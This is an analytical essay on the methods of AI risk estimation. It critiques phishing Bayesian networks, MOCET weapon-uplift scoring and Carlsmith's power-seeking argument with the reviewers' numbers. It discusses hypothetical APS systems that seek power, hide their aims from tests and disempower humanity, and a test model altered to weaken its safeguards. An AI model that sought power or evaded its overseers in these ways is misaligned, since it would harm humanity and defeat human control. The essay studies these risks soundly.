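FRI summarises the difference between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase. That is right for the later dates, but the 2030 figures differ by a factor of more than twelve. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would give an overall forecast of 6% for 2100, which differs from their forecast for either speed. Since progress can't be both slow and rapid, a model should use one speed throughout each simulated future.

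FRI also calculated the ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk for each respondent and then took the median, which avoids dividing one median by another. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes 67% of the risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow.

Forecasts for several dates also show how the expected yearly risk changes over time, which a question about one year can't. In the rapid scenario, the medians imply a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% from then until 2100. We would expect a falling rate from people who are unsure how dangerous AI is and would take each safe decade as evidence of lower risk. It could also mean that the forecasters expect society to adapt, or that they prefer round numbers. FRI's epidemic surveys could collect similar evidence by asking about both 2028 and the thirty years starting in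 2028, then asking experts to explain any difference between their answers and a constant yearly rate.

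## Two smaller misuse models: a phishing network and a simulated threat score

A Bayesian network sets out a forecaster's reasoning as a diagram. Each variable, or "node", has a few possible states, and arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, argues that this structure makes disagreements clear, whereas they may stay hidden when experts give only a final risk estimate.

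In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a report from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when an AI model poses too much cyber risk. They criticise AI companies for treating limits as yes-or-no cut-offs and for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They would prefer developers to estimate the probability of crossing a limit and revise it as evidence arrives. Their example is phishing, but they describe their networks as "toy" models and don't propose a definitive limit.

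### Which nodes belong to a single email

The phishing case mixes variables that change with every email and variables that stay the same for years. The redraw test separates them:

| Variable | What it describes | When it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI linguistic mastery | How well AI can write deceptive messages | When better models appear |
| Model accessibility | Who can use capable AI | When developers change access |
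| Defender adaptation speed | How quickly defenders respond to new methods | Slowly, over years |
| Defence detection rate | The share of malicious emails that defenders catch | When defences or attackers' methods change |
| Volume of AI-enabled phishing | The number of attacks in a period | With each period |
| Technical email filtering | The filter protecting the target | With each organisation |
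| Threat-actor profile | The attacker's skill and aims | With each attacker |
| Lure credibility | How convincing a message is | With each message or campaign |
| Employee opens the email | The final outcome | With each email |

AI mastery, accessibility, adaptation speed and the detection rate describe lasting states of the world. Lure credibility and the employee's response describe a single attack. The attacker's profile varies between attackers but applies to every email a given attacker sends. Skill is a similar input in GovAI's bioterrorism model.

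Some probabilities in the network could have two meanings. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a node for the quality of AI-generated payloads, the malicious code that an attack delivers. A 30% probability of "expert-level" could mean that three in ten payloads reach that level, or that someone has 30% credence that AI can produce such payloads reliably.

The network's final output can also be a credence. Jackson and colleagues suggest a node for the overall threshold, with states such as "Low", "High" and "Intolerable". A 20% probability of "Intolerable" would express uncertainty about whether the current situation is intolerable, rather than a prediction that one year in five will be.

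Some of the nodes have measured frequencies. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails in a large test set, with no false alarms. But it also found that models did significantly better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its intention. So the detection rate depends partly on the defender's choice of question, which probably stays the same for every email a company receives.

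Misses may also be correlated. If detection depends on an email's wording, a model might catch all 1,000 copies of a template or none. The average would still be 27.5 missed emails per thousand, but most campaigns would fail completely and a few would get every email through.

### From one email to a year of emails

A small network shows how much this matters. Suppose AI-written lures are either excellent or ordinary, and a company's filter is either strong or weak. The two are independent, and each possibility has credence 0.5. A strong filter stops 97% of malicious emails and a weak one stops half. Employees open 54% of excellent lures that reach them and 12% of ordinary ones. (Jackson and colleagues quote 54% and 12% as click rates for automated, personalised phishing and traditional phishing.)

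If the filter is weak, the chance that an employee opens a given malicious email is then 27% with excellent lures and 6% with ordinary ones. If the filter is strong, the chance is 1.6% with excellent lures and 0.4% with ordinary ones. A network that modeled only one email would return the average, 8.7%.

To extend the network to a year of 20 emails, a modeller needs 20 copies of the email-specific nodes, all connected to the same nodes for lasting states. If the emails go to 20 different companies, they share the quality of AI but each company has its own filter. Reusing the 8.7% for every email instead would in effect redraw both the quality of AI and the filter each time.

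| How the year is modelled | At least one email opened | Five or more opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company: AI quality and filter shared | 51.4% | 16.7% |
| Twenty companies: AI quality shared, filters separate | 71.5% | 7.4% |
| 8.7% applied separately to each email | 84.0% | 2.6% |

Employees open an average of 1.75 emails in every row. But for a company with one filter, reusing the single-email result underestimates the probability of five or more opened emails in a year by a factor of more than six.

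The result of one attack can update the estimates for the next only if the attacks share nodes in the network. If an employee at the single company opens the first email, the credence in excellent lures combined with a weak filter rises from 25% to 77%, and the chance that someone opens the next email rises from 8.7% to 22%. Such updating is one of the main reasons Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks.

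The probabilities inside the network can be uncertain too. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's estimate as if it came from a data set, with a larger data set for a more confident expert. Counting a 10% estimate as 20 cases gives the true rate a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and counting it as 2,000 cases reduces that to about 0.7 points. Both weightings give a 10% chance for the next email. The difference affects the results for a year of emails only if the modeller makes the rate itself a node shared by all the emails. The network then contains a probability of frequency in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

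### Filling the network with numbers

Jackson and colleagues seem to overstate the contrast when they say that Monte Carlo simulations typically need established historical data, while Bayesian networks can give meaningful results with little data. SaferAI and GovAI ran their simulations largely on expert estimates, and a network also needs estimates, often more of them. A node with four states that depends on three others with three states each requires 27 sets of probabilities, or 81 separate numbers. If experts have to guess most of these, the result will mainly reflect their guesses.

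The two methods can be used together, as SaferAI's modellers do in their cyber report. A Bayesian network describes how variables depend on each other, and Monte Carlo simulation is one way to calculate the results.

Jackson and colleagues found plenty of information about phishing, but they say that extracting and combining it will take much work, and that no standard method exists for turning an AI system's test results into probabilities. One source they cite is the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which counted 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. Those counts could inform the node for volume, but they don't show how much of the fourfold increase is due to AI.

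They also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for products, and that nodes with only "success" and "failure" leave out partial successes. Someone has to keep reviewing the network's structure as well as its numbers. As one test, they suggest checking whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted later incidents. Even a well-tested network couldn't settle how much risk is tolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

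### How MOCET turns an answer into casualties

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, wanted a measure of real-world risk that software could calculate from a language model's own text. They intend it to inform safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and to be easier to interpret than a benchmark score. The calculation has five parts:

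1. They ask the model open-ended questions that someone planning an attack might ask, and divide each answer into steps.
2. For each step, software finds the 20 most similar items in a collection with known outcomes. The share of those items that were correct or successful becomes the step's success probability.
3. They multiply the step probabilities to get the chance that the whole plan works.
4. They multiply this by the average number of deaths and injuries in past events involving the same weapon. The result is the MOCET score, or expected casualties per incident.
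5. They multiply the score by 30, their figure for mass murders in the United States in 2017, to get expected casualties per year.

Kim and Potluri tested a small, freely available model altered to weaken its safeguards. For questions about sarin, a chemical weapon, the estimated chance of success was 0.82% and past events averaged 2,315 casualties, which gave a score of 18.94 casualties per incident, or about 568 a year. For anthrax, the chance was 1.18% and past events averaged about 50 casualties, which gave a score of 0.58 per incident, or 17.5 a year.

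Both scores match success probability multiplied by average casualties, so the averages don't require a simulation. The paper's formula is harder to interpret. It multiplies each run's harm by that run's expected success probability and averages over the runs. If a failed run has zero harm, this counts the chance of failure twice, and the sarin score would be only about 0.16.

The casualty figures can introduce another double count. Kim and Potluri list more than 20 events involving the poison ricin, with 11 casualties in total, so at least nine of those events harmed nobody. Their average of 0.55 casualties per event already includes these. Multiplying it by a chance of success would lower the estimate a second time to account for failure.

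### What one run could stand for

Kim and Potluri treat each step as a Bernoulli trial, a chance event with two possible outcomes. They don't specify how many runs they used or what changes from one run to the next, so a "run" could mean at least three things.

A run could represent a new attempt with the same instructions, where only the attacker's luck changes. With the sarin figures, more than 99% of runs would produce no casualties and the rest would produce 2,315. The average would be 19 with a standard deviation of about 209, and this spread would be stochastic.

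A run could also represent a new attacker who gets a different answer from the AI. One answer might have a 0.1% chance of working and another 3%, giving expected casualties of about 2 and 69. The average would then be over attackers, and the spread would show how much the quality of answers varies. Attackers hardly differ in the simulation, which has no input for skill and assumes that they cannot check facts, ask follow-up questions or choose the best of several answers.

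A run could instead be a new guess about one answer the model has already written. Each instruction in that text is either right or wrong for everyone who follows it. If 11 of the 20 most similar items were correct, the resulting 55% is a credence that this instruction is right, based on a frequency among other items. The average is then the expected casualties given what the analyst knows, and the spread shows how unsure the analyst is about the text. An expert could reduce the spread by checking the answer.

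Treating a run as a guess seems to fit the calculation best, because the step probabilities come from how often similar information was correct, rather than from attackers' skill or luck. Kim and Potluri acknowledge that the method assumes correct information is enough to estimate risk. But their yearly figure has 30 incidents, so it matters whether the 30 attackers share the same mistakes:

| Thirty sarin attempts in a year | At least one success | Two or more successes | Expected casualties |
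| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each attempt succeeds or fails independently | 21.9% | 2.5% | 570 |
| All attackers follow one text that is entirely right or fails | 0.82% | 0.82% | 570 |

If all 30 attackers follow the same text, the model implies a 99.2% chance of no casualties and a 0.82% chance of about 69,000. The top row applies if the mistakes in each attacker's answer are unrelated to those in the others. The truth is probably in between, because a language model that has learned something wrong is likely to repeat it to many users.

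Kim and Potluri compare their scores with familiar statistics, including an average of 18.86 casualties per gun incident. The sarin score is almost the same, but it combines a very small chance of thousands of casualties with a very large chance of none, whereas the gun figure is an average over incidents that happened.

### Errors that steps and models share

According to Kim and Potluri, a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the score by only about 1%. Their derivation covers probabilities that vary around their average, where the high and low values largely cancel out, but not an error that shifts every step in the same direction.

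An answer with eight steps, each with a 55% success probability, has a 0.84% chance of working, close to the sarin result. If four of the probabilities are 10% higher and four are 10% lower, the product falls by 4%. If all eight estimates are 10% above the true values, the estimated chance of success is more than twice the true one. Such a shared error is plausible because answering a question correctly may be easier than carrying out a practical step, and similar steps may share many of their 20 comparison items.

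Two annotators with PhD-level training gave the anthrax answers a 16.5% chance of success and the sarin answers a 0.5% chance. Their ratings would give expected casualties per incident of 8 for anthrax and 12 for sarin. With the automated probabilities, the sarin score is more than 30 times the anthrax score. So the comparison depends heavily on who or what estimates the chance of success.

Kim and Potluri describe the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, but consider them reliable for assessing safety measures because they always rise with the underlying probabilities. That is true for a fixed list of steps, but the number of steps also depends on how the model writes. With a 55% probability per step, six steps give a 2.8% chance of success and twelve give 0.08%, which is 36 times lower. If a new safeguard made answers longer, the score could fall even if the answers were just as useful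 to an attacker.

The study also concludes from the non-zero scores that openly available models can meaningfully lower barriers for attackers. But a score is above zero whenever every step has at least one successful item among its 20 neighbours. Measuring uplift would require a comparable score for attackers without AI, which the study doesn't include.

The yearly figures need even more caution, because multiplying by 30 assumes that everyone who commits a mass murder in the United States would attempt this kind of attack with this model's help. Kim and Potluri also use the same 30 incidents for both weapons, so adding the two yearly totals would count each attacker twice.

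A two-level simulation could still use MOCET's step probabilities to describe a year of attacks, if its outer loop draws which instructions are right and its inner loop draws each attacker's skill and luck. A Bayesian network can likewise represent a shared fact by connecting 20 phishing emails to one node for the quality of AI. With either method, the modeller has to decide which facts the attacks share.

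## Carlsmith's six premises on power-seeking AI

Attacks by people can happen many times, but arguments about AI systems taking power from humanity usually concern a one-time event. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the question of whether this will happen by 2070 into six premises. He estimates the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies these probabilities to get about 5%.

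Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk. He describes his numbers as subjective and unstable, and says he hasn't worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market.

### The argument and its numbers

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls "APS systems" (advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people.

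| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
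| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. He assigns 80% to premise 2 because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks. The other 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead.

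Carlsmith is less sure about premise 3. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But the premise is only about "practical" alignment, which means a system doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters. Developers could achieve that partly by limiting what the system can do. Tests might also expose many dangerous systems before deployment, unless they hide their aims.

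If premise 3 is true, people are probably building misaligned systems that are tempting to deploy, so Carlsmith gives premise 4 a probability of 65%. He doesn't go higher because smaller accidents would probably serve as warnings, and companies and governments would try hard to prevent $1 trillion in damage. For premise 5, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far from the loss of all human power. But a world where misaligned AI had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble. He says he hasn't thought much about premise 6.

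### What kind of claim each premise is

Premises 1 and 2 describe the state of technology and the economy. Luck and politics will influence both, but the outcome will be the same for every developer and every AI system.

Premise 3 also concerns a fact about technology. Some teams may build aligned systems while others fail, but at a given time they all face the same difference in difficulty between building aligned and misaligned systems. The 40% is Carlsmith's credence that this difference is large, not a prediction that 40% of APS systems will be misaligned, so the uncertainty wouldn't average out if more systems were built. The premise is also partly about people, because what looks attractive to deploy depends on who is deciding.

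Small changes in wording can change the type of claim. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) replaces premise 3 with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop misaligned goals, which is a claim about at least one system among many. Someone could be almost certain of that while thinking aligned systems are only slightly harder to build than misaligned ones, so a credence in one version can't substitute for a credence in the other. The review notes that its claims are closely related, but not identical, to Carlsmith's premises.

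Premise 4 also needs only some of the deployed systems to behave badly. Suppose for simplicity that a single system can do $1 trillion of damage. Then 65% could describe either 1,000 systems that each have an independent 0.105% chance of doing so, or a 65% credence in a flaw that all the systems share. Doubling the number of systems would raise the probability to 88% if the chances are independent, but leave it at 65% if the flaw is shared. Anyone simulating loss of control of AI has to choose between these assumptions. Carlsmith's 65% is for the premise as a whole, so it already allows for however many systems he expects, and multiplying it by that number would count them twice.

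Premise 5 depends on chance, on how people respond, and on facts that earlier premises have partly settled. For example, an accident might reveal the problem early, governments might cooperate or compete, and the difficulty of alignment that made the first failures likely would also make them hard to fix.

Premise 6 is mostly a value judgement. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. Whether an outcome meets that definition depends partly on facts, such as whether the AI systems in control would be conscious or share some human aims. But two people could agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether the outcome was a catastrophe.

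### One future, one credence

A single number suits each premise because each will turn out true or false only once. Kaplan and Garrick use probability the same way in their horse race example. A credence can also combine different kinds of uncertainty. For example, someone might give premise 5 a 70% chance of being true if governments and companies respond badly to early AI failures, and a 10% chance if they respond well. If that person thinks the two responses are equally likely, their credence in the premise is 40%.

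Reviewers of the report also gave credences, because Open Philanthropy asked them, in its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, for "rough subjective probabilities" and a loose sense of how they viewed each claim.

None of these numbers is a failure rate in the engineering sense. An engineer can count failures among thousands of pumps and use the rate to predict how many of the next thousand will fail, but there are no earlier histories in which to count how often alignment turned out to be hard. Carlsmith's 5% is his probability of a catastrophe by 2070, not the share of APS systems that will cause one or a steady yearly risk. He says the figure would be higher for later dates.

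Evidence about a premise would therefore change the estimate substantially. If the first three premises were true, Carlsmith's other numbers would give a 25% chance of catastrophe. If any of them were false, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be zero. The 5% estimate is an average of these two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

With low and high estimates for every premise, Carlsmith's answer runs from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood and with what he has been thinking about. Because his answer is a credence, the range shows how much his opinion might change, whereas a range around a probability of frequency would cover possible values of a real rate. The top of his range therefore doesn't describe an unusually dangerous world that might be the real one, as the 21% success rate did in the example of 20 attacks. Carlsmith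 dislikes putting probabilities on his own probabilities, and prefers to ask what he would conclude after more thought.

### The rise to more than 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added notes to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The notes don't include his reasons or new values for the premises.

Carlsmith's replies to a critic, Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggest one possible reason. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that few AI systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone. If AI abilities grow quickly, developers could pass through that narrow range without a warning. Soares also doubts that people would learn from a warning, since the coronavirus pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith thinks an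 AI attack that killed 50 million people would provoke bans and close international cooperation. But he was sympathetic to the point about the narrow range, and said he had been considering changing premise 5 to link it more closely to premise 4.

That change could explain the new estimate only if it was large. With the other five numbers fixed, premise 5 would have to rise from 40% to 78% to bring the product to 10%. Premise 3 would have to rise by the same amount if it alone changed. No other single premise could raise the product to 10%. Even certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise it only to 7.9%.

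### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think Carlsmith's method gives low probabilities whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, calls the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his account of three mistakes. First, people multiply probabilities without assuming that the earlier stages happened, or they try to assume it but don't adjust their estimates enough. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

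Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. By late March, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. People who have learned to distrust confident predictions might hesitate to give either number, even though 75% sounds modest.

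Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith. If people try to look reasonably uncertain and give each of n premises about 50%, the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

Carlsmith anticipated this objection and included a three-premise version in an appendix. He gives 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to catastrophe following. The product is 4.6%, slightly less than with six premises. This is only weak evidence that using six premises didn't lower his estimate, because he already knew his first result and admits he had got used to thinking in six premises.

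Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so the criticism can't be of that step. However closely several claims are linked, the probability that they are all true is exactly the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If one person judges each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true, the product is that person's credence in the whole chain. If the result seems too low, at least one of their answers doesn't match what they believe.

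### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The first mistake is to forget the earlier premises. Suppose the person above, who thinks a good and a bad response to early AI failures are equally likely, accepts the first three premises. If the response is bad, they see a 90% chance of $1 trillion in damage and a 70% chance that this would grow into disempowerment. If it is good, the chances are 40% and 10%. The averages are 65% and 40%, which are also Carlsmith's numbers for premises 4 and 5, and their product is 26%.

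The correct probability of both premises is half of 63% plus half of 4%, or 33.5%. Damage of $1 trillion would be a sign that the response was bad, so this person should raise their credence in premise 5 to 52% once they assume premise 4. With Carlsmith's other numbers, the final answer would be 6.6% instead of 5.1%.

Carlsmith's premises describe one sequence of events, so each premise that comes true can be strong evidence about the next. SaferAI's cyber experts, by contrast, estimated averages over many attacks.

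Evidence about one premise can bear on another even when nothing in the world connects them. Carlsmith says that how easy alignment is seems unrelated to when APS systems arrive or how well society responds. He thinks these questions are linked mostly through our knowledge, because if people like Yudkowsky turn out to be right about one of them, they are more likely to be right about the others. Nuclear engineers would call this a state-of-knowledge correlation.

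A general doubt about an argument is easy to count several times when the argument is split into premises. Carlsmith worries that his whole picture is too specific and that he mostly talks to people who share his concerns, and he has tried to allow for both in his numbers. If someone has a 20% credence that the picture is completely wrong, the final probability should fall by a fifth, but if they lower all six premises by a fifth, it falls by almost three-quarters. Most of the doubt belongs in the early premises, because if those come true, the picture is probably not completely wrong.

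Kaufman accepts that it is hard to imagine earlier stages as true, but he defends the method. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that people could one day revive someone by scanning their frozen brain and simulating it on a computer. Kaufman replies that all his probabilities were conditional. He adds that businesses often use the same method, with fairly good results, to predict how many potential customers will complete every step towards a purchase.

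The comparison with customers works less well for Carlsmith's premises. A business can measure each step's rate among the people who completed the previous step, so the rates are conditional. If keen customers are more likely to pass every step, the later rates reflect that. But someone assigning a probability to a premise about AI in 2070 has to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and the probability will reflect links between the premises only if the person thinks of them.

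The product covers only futures in which all six premises are true, so Carlsmith says it is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Better conditional estimates can't account for the routes it leaves out. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without strong incentives, and a system that doesn't quite qualify as APS might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares would add more, mainly because of accidental releases. These routes alone would bring the total to 10% only if they were about as likely as the chain itself.

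Soares also suggests writing survival as a chain of conditions. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. Moderate illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which aren't Soares's own estimates, would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that this is right only if survival requires all three conditions, and that a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

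His reply is correct, and the same standard applies to his own chain. Someone who estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe one way and a 22.5% chance of survival another way has made a mistake, because the two should add up to 100%. Carlsmith's appendix includes a version about survival, which gives 95%, but it uses the same numbers to add up the ways a premise could be false, so it can't be used to detect such a mistake.

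### How far the reviewers differ

Carlsmith published twelve reviewers' estimates with *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, along with later estimates from 21 superforecasters. Nine of the reviewers gave a number for every premise. In the table, the product is a row's six numbers multiplied together, and the last column gives each reviewer's listed overall probability, which didn't have to match the product.

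| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Great damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
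| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

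Soares, who merged some of the premises, gave an overall probability of at least 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's. Thorstad's figure is so low mostly because of his answers for premises 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's 40% for each, his product would be 0.7%.

Moderate disagreements about individual premises can also produce large gaps between final estimates. Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment and great damage. He gave each of the other three premises about half Carlsmith's probability or less, and his final estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's. Lifland agreed with Carlsmith on premises 1 and 6 but gave higher probabilities for premises 2 through 5, and his final estimate is six times Carlsmith's.

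This spread doesn't show how opinion varies among AI experts. Open Philanthropy invited some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, and it didn't make a priority of finding machine-learning researchers. The spread is also no guide to how often AI would cause a catastrophe, since every reviewer was judging the same future. (A later simulation, called "Dissolving AI Risk", mixes different people's answers to questions like these.)

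The reviews offer some evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel was surprised that his premises implied only 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He accepts that the long chain may have lowered his answer. Kokotajlo gave an overall probability of 65%, well above the 44% he got by multiplying his premises, partly because he was worried about the fallacy. Soares made estimates with both versions of the argument and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. In these cases the chain lowered the answer by a factor of between 1.1 and about 5. The effect may be real, but it is much smaller than the disagreement between reviewers, whose overall figures differ by a factor of nearly 200 even without Thorstad's and one other very low answer.

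The superforecasters' median overall probability is five times the product of their median premises. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group's median premises don't have to multiply to its median overall probability, even if each member's own numbers do. Using their 40% for premise 6 instead of Carlsmith's 95% also cuts their product by more than half, and much of that difference may be about values rather than about AI.

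Wallace and the anonymous software engineer also both put the overall risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace, who gave no number for premise 6, thought there was only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would do great damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. If APS systems became feasible and neither reviewer changed any other estimate, the product of Wallace's estimates would rise from 1.7% to 17%, and the product of the engineer's from 2.3% to 2.5%.

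## The "Dissolving AI Risk" simulation: averaging over people's probabilities

Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates ranging from practically zero to at least 77% for the same event. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, tried to turn this kind of disagreement into a probability distribution. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bates's "best estimate" was 1.6%, and he claimed that the risk was more likely than not below 3%.

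The 1.6% in "Dissolving AI Risk" comes mostly from the choice of average. The second claim depends on treating combinations of other people's opinions as possible worlds, each with its own true risk.

### From survey answers to 5,000 products

Bates recruited respondents through Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites whose readers often discuss AI risk. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's premises to the contest by dropping the 2070 deadline and asking respondents to assume that AGI had been invented. He also added a premise to exclude deliberate misuse.

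| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI encounters inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
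| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average of direct answers about the overall risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates ran the simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one person's answer to each of the six premises at random and multiplied the answers. One run could combine the views of six people, and only about one run in 130 million would take every answer from the same person. SaferAI's simulation, by contrast, takes all the values in a run from one expert.

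Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. As Bates correctly explains, the distribution is lopsided because one very high answer cannot offset one very low answer. For example, six answers of 60% give a product of about 5%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%.

This explains why the typical product is lower than the average product. It doesn't show that the average is too high.

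### Billions of stars and one future

Bates took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord consider why we see no signs of other civilisations. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for factors such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. The answer can be large, which makes the lack of signs puzzling. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead repeatedly multiplied estimates of each factor drawn at random from the literature. Many of the products were tiny, so an apparently empty universe need not be surprising even if the average number of civilisations is high.

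Suppose we have 10% credence that a civilisation arises at one star in a billion, and 90% credence that civilisations practically never arise. The expected number of civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars is then ten, but there is a 90% chance that the galaxy has none. If we drew the unknown rate separately for each star, the chance of an empty galaxy would be only about one in 22,000.

The spread matters here because billions of stars share the same unknown rate, just as the 20 attacks shared one unknown success probability. For a single star, the chance of a civilisation is one in ten billion under either calculation. Bates's catastrophe is like the single star, because humanity can permanently lose power only once. The probability of that catastrophe depends on the average of the possible risks, not on how widely they vary.

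Simulating the six premises can't change that average either. Because the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, apart from sampling error. When a reader raised this point, Bates multiplied the means and got 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation.

Bates got 1.6% by using the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 1% to odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product, and the geometric mean of 5,000 odds is the 5,000th root of their product.

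The averages for single premises in the table above also use the geometric mean of odds, and their product is 18.7%. Multiplying the answers first and then averaging the products by the same rule gives 1.6%. The rule gives extra weight to probabilities near 0% or 100%, and many answers to single premises were close to 100%, while many products were close to 0%. Bates attributes the fall to taking uncertainty into account, but uncertainty alone would leave the arithmetic mean at about 9.7%.

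### Mixing optimists and pessimists

Drawing the answer to each premise separately also lowers the arithmetic mean. One reader illustrated this with an optimist who gives 10% to all six premises and a pessimist who gives 99% to all six. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a computer picks one of the two people at random for each premise, the mean product is only 2.6%. Most of the 64 combinations match neither person's view, and 63 include at least one answer from the optimist, which keeps the product below 10%.

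Another reader suggested keeping each respondent's answers together and comparing the results, which Bates did:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Each answer drawn separately | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, so people who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. Bates acknowledged that his method is very sensitive to such correlations. But he found few strong ones between individual questions, and argued that an error of about 50% was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

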